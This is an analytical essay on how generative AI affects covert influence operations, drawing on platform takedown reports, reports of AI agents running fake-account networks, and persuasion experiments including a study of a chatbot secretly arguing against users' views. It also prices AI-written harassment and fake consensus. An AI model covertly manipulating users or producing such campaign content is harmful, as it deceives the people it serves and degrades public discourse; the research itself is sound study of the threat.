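DRAGONBRIDGE is also a rare case in which one operator used AI video for several years while a platform measured the results. It used AI-generated footage as early as 2022. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it posted thousands of videos and comments with synthetic voices and presenters to promote a false "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Almost no real users engaged with them, and the Taiwanese press noted their low view counts. Butler concludes that AI-generated images and videos did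 not significantly increase the network's engagement from real viewers.

Google gives no figures comparing the AI videos with the others, and the videos were a weak test of what AI could add. Some of the presenters were obviously computer-animated, and they usually introduced the same stock images and awkwardly translated scripts that the network had used before. A small part of the network did better on X. According to Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, those accounts posed as Americans, tried to gain followers, used AI images and copied posts from real users, and they got some engagement from people who seemed genuine. Because the accounts changed their personas, how they sought followers and their images at the same time, nobody can say how much the images contributed.

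Generators have improved greatly since then, but the published record no longer shows whether the network's audience has grown. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same network, without naming it, and lists 1,763 channels removed in April, 5,090 in May and 2,320 in June. The total of 9,173 is about a third below the quarterly average for 2023. The bulletin contains no view counts. A fall in removals could mean that the network is shrinking, that Google catches less of it, or that it now opens fewer channels and puts more work into each.

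The bulletin also shows that influence operations are not mainly a contest between great powers. It covers more than a hundred campaigns over three months, and the channels Google removed included 992 that supported an Indian party in Hindi and Marathi, 818 that backed Azerbaijan, and 157 run from within the United States that favoured one American party over another. Domestic operators already write like locals, so they gain less than foreign ones from AI's fluency in many languages.

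### What AI added to the networks Meta removed

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers the first half of the year. Meta found generative AI in every influence network the report describes, from simple profile pictures to software that automatically produces and publishes several kinds of content. A year earlier, generative AI had been an occasional tactic of the best-funded operators.

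If all the networks use AI, differences in their audiences must come largely from something else. The table adds up the followers of each network's Pages, groups and Instagram accounts, so it counts people more than once if they followed more than one kind.

| Network and main target | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, for several clients in many countries | 1,263 | 280,500 | $100 |
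| France and Spain, aimed at France and French-speaking Africa | 38 | 189,600 | $21,400 |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan | 118 | 100,800 | none reported |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 | none reported |
| Russia, aimed at Moldova, Libya and others | 41 | 64,600 | $27,600 |
| Iran, aimed at Nigeria, South Africa and others | 48 | 17,400 | none reported |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | $1,400 |
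| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the United States | 88 | 500 | none reported |
| Russia, the International Burke Institute | 24 | 400 | $6,400 |

The Burke Institute, the fake research centre that OpenAI also exposed, had the most elaborate AI personas of the nine. Its invented analysts and journalists had AI-generated portraits, biographies and research articles, as well as videos of them speaking to the camera. They attracted about 400 followers for $6,400 of advertising, or $16 per follower.

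The network in France and Spain paid about 11 cents per follower. Meta believes freelancers ran it for Russian clients. The operators gave their Pages local names and first advertised patriotic material without a political message, then added political posts once people had followed the Pages. The comparison with the Burke Institute is rough, since some followers came without advertising and the institute may have wanted website readers more than followers. Security Affairs reported that an earlier Romanian network spent around $177,000 on advertisements and had 18,300 Page followers, or nearly $10 per follower.

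AI probably helped distribution most in the Israeli network. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists. Clusters of automated fake accounts, connected to a commercial AI service, wrote comments that fitted each post, so that the platform would treat the post as popular and show it to more people. The Internet Research Agency had needed staff to write such comments. The Israeli network had the largest following in the table and used almost no advertising, but Meta does not say how many of those followers were real or how many came because of the comments.

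Follower counts are a poor measure of an audience. An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 had about 41,000 Instagram followers but minimal engagement from real users, according to The Record. The later Iranian network aimed at the United States seems to have done somewhat better. A spokesperson told Axios that its reach was "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited" (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). Its personas posed as American students, activists and designers. They shared political memes, tagged journalists, and wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose joint posts, but none accepted.

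Meta could describe the reach of the operations it removes with numbers instead of adjectives. Its reports on widely viewed content give the number of accounts that saw the most popular posts, but it publishes no comparable figures for these operations. A network's follower count no longer sets even a rough limit on its reach, because recommended posts also reach people who follow none of its accounts.

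Meta argues that its defences still work because they look for coordinated behaviour and technical traces, which convincing text does not hide. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that copied newspapers, now tries to place large numbers of crude advertisements on Meta's platforms, but Meta says it usually blocks them before anyone sees them. If so, producing more advertisements gains the operator little. However, Meta's evidence comes from networks it caught, so Meta can't tell from it how many escaped. Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody in Pakistan had mass-produced, apparently to sell once they had built up an account history, which text generators do not produce.

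Meta still reports on influence operations, but less often than it used to. It published a quarterly report in May 2025 and announced a change of format that August. Its next reports came out in December 2025, March 2026 and August 2026, and the two from 2026 each cover six months. They include follower counts and advertising budgets, the two most useful figures for studying costs, but readers have to wait up to half a year for them.

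### Networks run by AI agents

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had gone beyond automating comments and were using AI agents to run whole networks of accounts. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the investigation, which relied on American officials and security researchers. The operators adapted Chinese models that anyone can download. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political material and coordinated their posts. Officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

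The Iranian campaign has the best evidence of an audience. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) cites the Times' figure of nearly 80,000 followers for accounts that posed as Americans, shared memes critical of Republicans and tagged journalists. All these details match a network in Meta's report that had 35 accounts and 79,400 followers. But Meta reports only that AI made some of that network's content, and says it has not yet seen hostile groups use agents on a large scale.

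Both accounts could be true. American officials may know what ran on the operators' computers, while Meta sees only what arrived on its platforms. But if this is the same network, its small size makes the operation less novel. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand, as the Agency did with far more. Agents would have saved the Iranians some wages, but accounts run by people can also attract 2,300 followers each.

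One of the Israeli campaigns operated at a scale that people would find hard to match. A Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents built on a DeepSeek model. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts about the coming Israeli election, some for Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him, to raise engagement. A co-founder said they had little success, and Meta says it removed most of the accounts.

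The company describes the project as defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and admits that it should have told the platforms. Posting on both sides fits that explanation, but it would also suit a client who wanted to intensify the dispute. A company accused of manipulating an election has reason to play down its results, so its assessment of them deserves some caution. The loss of nine accounts in ten is easier to believe, because accounts bought in bulk often fail. At ten cents per account, that loss raises the price of a working account to only a dollar. The agents could cheaply operate the accounts that survived, but this didn't guarantee that the comments would interest anyone.

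Officials said only that the Chinese campaign had experimented with similar methods. Kyle Crichton of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Times that agents do more than increase scale, because they can also pass as human users. If he is right, the accounts that investigators have found will be the less convincing ones.

### Volume since 2024

Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, tracked Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, when AI had already made content cheap to produce. Its paper *More sophistication, less slop* reports that the accounts halved their number of posts over that time. The posts did not get longer, and the number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it, and that few have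 adopted agents to open accounts.

With AI, an operator could publish several times as much for the same money, but Russian and Chinese operators published half as much. This suggests they did not think more posts would help them, as one would expect if attention or durable accounts were the bottleneck. They may also have moved their effort to other platforms, or X may have removed the busiest accounts.

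Another explanation, which would undermine the finding, is that Two Six missed some fake accounts. It can count only those it recognises, so if AI has made the better ones look like ordinary users, their posts drop out of the count and measured volume can fall even when real volume rises. The steady number of accounts makes this less likely, but new, crude accounts could have replaced those that now escape detection. The company sells this kind of analysis and offers the full study only on request, so outsiders can't easily check how it identified the accounts.

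X's figure of 200,000 accounts is far higher than Two Six's maximum of 11,000 Chinese ones, possibly because the two numbers describe different things. The farm X reported included accounts that X suspended after two or three posts, which would hardly show up in a count of active accounts. X also didn't say how many of the 200,000 had anything to do with politics. Counts from the same source over time would therefore be a better measure of whether operations are growing, but those are now rare.

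### What outsiders can no longer check

The best public measurement of unread propaganda predates ChatGPT. On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the American midterm elections. Human operators using slow and clumsy methods had produced 705,864 tweets, and DiResta reports that 592,333 of them, or 84%, received no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements, and one of the Iranian networks attracted some attention. A few of the Iranian accounts were also active on Reddit, where they endorsed left-wing candidates for lower offices.

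That figure is also imperfect, because a network's accounts can like each other's posts, so some of the other 16% may have had no real readers either. Independent researchers could at least examine the data and describe its limits, but nobody outside X can do the same for the 200,000 accounts of August 2026. Once a platform deletes an account, its posts, followers and replies disappear from public view. Linvill could test X's announcement only because Clemson had kept copies, and Stan, who reported his result, had not seen the spreadsheet behind it.

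Fewer people now do this work. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. It then shut down under what she describes as political pressure from people who denied the 2020 election result. The Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda, lost its funding. DiResta was involved in these disputes and writes from that position, but the lack of detail in X's announcement shows the loss of data. A State Department contractor has since advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and map networks of bots.

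By early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from the exchanges through which platforms warned one another about covert networks. Stanford researchers then found accounts that Meta had already identified, 81 of them linked to China, still active on X. An operator whose persona survives on one platform after exposure on another keeps some of the followers and account history it invested in. Some cooperation continues. A tip from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute's accounts, and in its bulletin Google credits Meta and the Atlantic Council's DFRLab with leads.

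Finding out who paid for an operation is harder than finding its accounts. Investigators may be able to use login records and devices to trace a network to China or Iran, but these seldom reveal who ordered the work. Meta traced the network aimed at Azerbaijan to Azerbaijanis living in Iran, and the network run from Bulgaria and aimed at Europe and the United States to a Ukrainian expatriate. Neither finding establishes that a government was involved. Who paid matters to a study of costs because a private firm that bills a client by the number of followers can profit even if the followers are fake.

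## From being seen to changing minds

Advertising can put a post on a thousand screens for less than a dollar, but the operator gains nothing if everyone who sees it thinks and acts as before. A campaign's total effect is the product of two numbers:

total effect = people reached × effect per person reached

The number of minds a post changes is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect per person. A post that reaches 1,000 people and persuades one in ten changes 100 minds, while a post that reaches a million and persuades one in a thousand changes 1,000. The effect per person is the difference between what people think after seeing the message and what they would have thought without it. It must be measured among the people who see the message, who may be harder or easier to persuade than the general public.

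The price of a changed mind is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who change their minds. If it costs a cent to reach somebody and one person in 200 changes their mind, each changed mind costs $2. AI could lower this price by making people cheaper to reach or messages more persuasive. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that reach usually matters more because it varies more. A popular post often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but few messages are tens of times as persuasive as the average.

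### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied this reasoning to Facebook links about Covid-19 vaccines in a 2024 paper in *Science*. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains how they estimated the two numbers. In randomised experiments, they showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed participants' intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The only quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health.

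*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) used such ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links from the first three months of the rollout. It combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the users who had viewed the link. The experiments had 18,725 participants, and the Facebook data covered about 233 million Americans.

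The links drew 2.7 billion views, but only 0.3% of those, or about 8 million, went to links that fact-checkers had flagged as false. One headline from a respected news outlet, suggesting that a doctor had died because of the vaccine, drew 54.9 million. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by an estimated 2.28 points, 46 times as much. Across 233 million users, that is about 117,000 people for flagged links and 5.3 million for unflagged ones.

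Flagged links did more harm per view than unflagged stories. Dividing 117,000 people by 8 million views gives about 1.5 lost intentions per hundred views. If the unflagged stories were half as persuasive per view, they would have needed about 750 million views to do 46 times as much harm.

Both totals are probably too high, because people in an experiment have to look at headlines they might scroll past on Facebook. The ratio is more reliable, since it stays the same if the experiments exaggerated both effects equally. Fact-checking may explain part of the gap, because Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people. The study suggests that an operator can have more effect by sharing a real but alarming story from a large newspaper than by inventing one, and AI saves almost nothing on a story that already exists.

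### Experiments with paid readers

In 2021, Goldstein and colleagues tested their GPT-3 articles in a persuasion experiment with about 8,200 American adults. They measured how many people agreed with the main claim of a real propaganda article after reading that article, a GPT-3 article arguing the same point, or nothing on the subject. Agreement was 24.4% among people who read nothing, 47.4% after the original propaganda and 43.5% after the GPT-3 version. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by about 83% as much as the human-written ones, and cost much less to produce.

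These are large effects, but the participants answered after reading one article with nobody arguing against it. People who meet the same claim in a feed may ignore it, distrust the source or read a rebuttal. The experiment is better evidence that AI can replace a propagandist than that either would persuade a fifth of the public. DC Weekly's articles likewise remained about as persuasive after the site switched to AI.

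### Experiments with paid conversations

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a finished model further to make it persuasive (post-training) raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

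Cheap content makes narrow targeting affordable, but narrow targeting is worthwhile only if tailored messages persuade better than a general one, and the effect of tailoring is weak. Quelle and colleagues cite some evidence in favor of tailoring, an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it knew basic facts about its opponent, but that experiment was far smaller. A 51% gain in persuasiveness from post-training is still worth no more to an operator than a 51% larger audience.

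*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. The researchers randomly matched participants with an AI model or a human persuader for a text conversation about one of ten British policy proposals, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how many more points each group of persuaders moved participants than the control chat did.

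| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

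The AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The size of the effect closely tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which was about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

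This limits what a covert operator can gain. A persona that pretends to be human can't send 300 words in a second without giving itself away, so it would lose the AI's lead over experts. It would still do about as well as the coached debaters and twice as well as ordinary survey workers, who are probably a better comparison for the low-paid staff of a troll factory. For a troll factory, AI would make each conversation more persuasive as well as cheaper.

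### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the same proposals a second time, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An operator who wants to influence a vote would therefore have to hold the conversations shortly before it or repeat them. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

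Operators also care more about actions than attitudes. In a separate test, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and asked whether they would donate any of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect.

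*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the fact-filled conversations that shift opinions best were less effective at getting people to act. An operator may therefore need one kind of conversation to get people to a rally and another to make them dislike a policy.

In all these experiments, the researchers paid the participants. Those in the British study earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. A professional canvasser at £140 an hour cost about £33 for the same conversation, while an AI's computing costs a few pence. When an AI replaces the canvasser, nearly all of the remaining cost is payment for the participant's attention. An operator's targets usually get no pay and can stop reading at any moment.

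### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what that attention costs. It follows the political scientist John Zaller in treating persuasion as two steps, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance.

The Yale researchers also measured acceptance. In their first experiment, 5,198 people either watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, chatted with an AI that argued the same, or watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the AI each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and 5 points of that remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human. In a second experiment,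 with 5,267 people and three issues, chatbots did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

These chatbots were weaker than those in the British study, partly because they were older and partly because they wrote less. They typically wrote under 300 words in a whole conversation, about as many as the British study's AI wrote in one reply.

To estimate what it costs to get someone to receive a message, the researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, plus 5 cents each for computing. If five in every hundred conversations persuade a voter, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar made conversations cheaper because more people accepted. Recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, was cheaper still.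 For comparison, the researchers also priced YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, after an advertisement on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, after an advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

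The video and the chatbot did equally well in the experiment, but Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot's effect would be 100 times as large in real use. They asked 12 experts how much of an experimental effect would survive in real advertising. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. They acknowledge both choices, which largely determine the result. The next table shows the cost per persuaded voter with the same discount for both methods, and adds the highest advertising price that Google publishes.

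| Method | 1% of the effect survives | 14% survives | All of it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement at $50 per thousand views | $100 | $7 | $1 |
| Advertisement at $8.10 per thousand views | $16 | $1.16 | $0.16 |
| Chat, after an advertisement on Meta | $7,360 | $526 | $74 |

The published comparison is between the top left figure and the bottom right one. One reason to discount chats less is that people who choose to start a conversation are paying attention, while many viewers look away from an advertisement. But if 14% of an advertisement's effect survives, a $3.68 chat would have to persuade about half of its participants to match the advertisement.

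The framework also covers scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would win about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million Americans saw it, the chatbot would hold about 1.1 million conversations and win 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach about 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. By Chen and colleagues' own figures, the two methods win about the same number of votes per million people who see an advertisement, 440 for the chat invitation and 500 for the YouTube video, although they conclude that ordinary campaigning is currently much easier to scale. The main obstacle for both is buying millions of views.

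A university ran the Meta advertisements, which probably helped recruitment, and a covert operator with an unknown brand would do worse. But a persona can also reply to strangers uninvited. An unreviewed reply from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 0.16 cents, so if one in 500 started a real conversation, each conversation would cost 80 cents, excluding the cost of accounts. That is less than a quarter of the price on Meta. Chen and colleagues did not test this method, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumed response rate.

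### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

A company that runs a popular chatbot could secretly try to persuade its users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test this for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Registered voters from three American states used it for a month, and the researchers then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this hidden persuasion, though people in one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week.

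The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy were on a ballot, the estimated shift would be 1 percentage point from the hidden arguments, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21 points from the conversation.

Many people never encountered the hidden arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. They had chosen basic income because conversations about money and jobs would give the chatbot chances to mention it; conversations about abortion or immigration were much rarer.

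The results fit the formula at the start of this section. Assignment to the hidden arguments raised the share of people who encountered them by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives 0.034, so reaching everyone would only have doubled the effect. People who encountered the hidden arguments changed their views only a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing mention is weaker than a sustained argument. Timing also explains part of the difference, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

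Participants knew they were in a study, and a bolder chatbot might have persuaded more of them, though it would also have been easier to notice. A persona in an online group has the same problem, because most conversations there aren't about the operator's subject and a persona that keeps bringing it up looks suspicious. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents that spend months in a community would easily persuade its members, although several agents that agree with each other might do better than one chatbot.

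### What Americans saw in 2016

Facebook's estimate of the Internet Research Agency's audience leaves out how often each person saw its content, but researchers have measured individual exposure on Twitter. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and collected posts from the accounts they followed to count how many came from Russian influence accounts. About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to these accounts. Strong Republicans saw the most, and users saw far more posts from news outlets and politicians than from the Russian accounts. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or voting.

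This design could have detected a sizeable shift among ordinary users, so such a shift is unlikely. It was much less able to detect an effect on the most exposed 1%, who are only 15 people in a sample of 1,500. In a simple comparison between those 15 and everyone else, chance alone could produce a difference of half a standard deviation. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers might cut that to about 0.3, which is still close to the effect of the openly persuasive conversation in the basic income study. This design could easily miss a smaller effect on those 15 people, but such an effect would barely change the national average. If 1% of users moved by 0.3 standard deviations, the average across all users would move by 0.003.

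The study was also observational. People who chose to follow these accounts, or to follow friends who shared their posts, probably differed from other users in ways the survey did not capture. Many may already have agreed with the posts, which would leave little room for change. The researchers knew which posts could have appeared in a person's timeline but not which ones the person read. They did not cover Facebook or Instagram, where the Agency also had large audiences, or the effects of the hacked Democratic emails on news coverage. They also warn that the campaign could have damaged faith in American elections in ways they did not measure.

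In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to leave this pattern largely unchanged. They argue that most people will still see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. They expect the greatest effects among less capable groups, which can now produce content and monitor people in ways they could not before, and in AI systems that absorb the views of the governments that control their development.

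### When volume is the aim

Some campaigns try to crowd out a subject, silence a critic, make a fringe view look popular or convince people that nothing online is trustworthy. They can do this without changing anyone's opinion of a policy. Cheap content should help these campaigns most, because the number of posts may matter more than how persuasive each one is.

**Flooding a subject.** In interviews by Daepp and colleagues, people in Taiwan described campaigns to crowd out other subjects. For example, when the government mistranslated a satellite alert as a missile warning shortly before the 2024 election, operators released bursts of posts varied with AI to try to shape how people understood the event. The interviews show that operators use this tactic, but not that people heard less about other subjects as a result.

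Flooding can also target AI models. Quelle and colleagues report that the pro-Kremlin Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 on about 150 websites, or roughly 66 a day on each. They also cite a study in *Nature* which found that language models rate governments more favourably when users ask in the national language of a country with tighter control of its media. That shows propaganda in training data can affect a model's answers, but the study concerns media that dominate a whole language, not a foreign network adding to the far larger supply of text in English. The effect on voters also depends on how many of them ask AI models about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

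**Harassing critics.** An operator may need to reach only one person. At the earlier prices, a thousand hostile replies to a journalist would cost $400 if people wrote them and about $1.60 if GPT-6.2 Astra wrote them without review. A hundred accounts for posting them would cost about $10, at ten cents each. Content is the main expense when people write the replies, so AI removes most of the cost if the model generates the replies as asked and the platform doesn't delete the accounts first.

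Harassment of this kind predates generative AI. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass Chinese dissidents abroad. There is some evidence that online abuse silences its targets. In a 2020 UNESCO survey of women journalists, 73% said they had experienced online violence, and 30% said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey did not separate organised campaigns from ordinary abuse.

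**Faking agreement.** Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to believe that posts reflected a real consensus when AI had varied the wording than when the posts were copied and pasted. The experiment is the best direct evidence that cheap rewording does more than save money. But it concerns what people think others believe, and someone can think an opinion is popular without adopting it. The operator also has to show several posts to the same person.

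An account's old comments can also undermine the illusion. One person in India who had hired an operation to comment on her behalf found that the same accounts had previously supported the party she opposed. Even if AI writes an account's new comments, readers may still find the old ones.

It may be easier to make people suspicious than to persuade them. In the basic income study, people whose chatbot had a hidden purpose rated it about 0.12 standard deviations more biased than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. That difference was more than three times as large as the change in their political opinion. They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot, though their overall trust in it did not measurably fall. A company would want to avoid this suspicion, but an operator who wants people to distrust chatbots or social media could count it as a success.

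Such an operator may not need readers. After X took down the Chinese accounts that had criticised data centres, politicians used the takedown to dismiss real opposition to the centres, although the posts that Clemson recovered had almost no audience. Cheaper or more persuasive posts would not have increased that damage.
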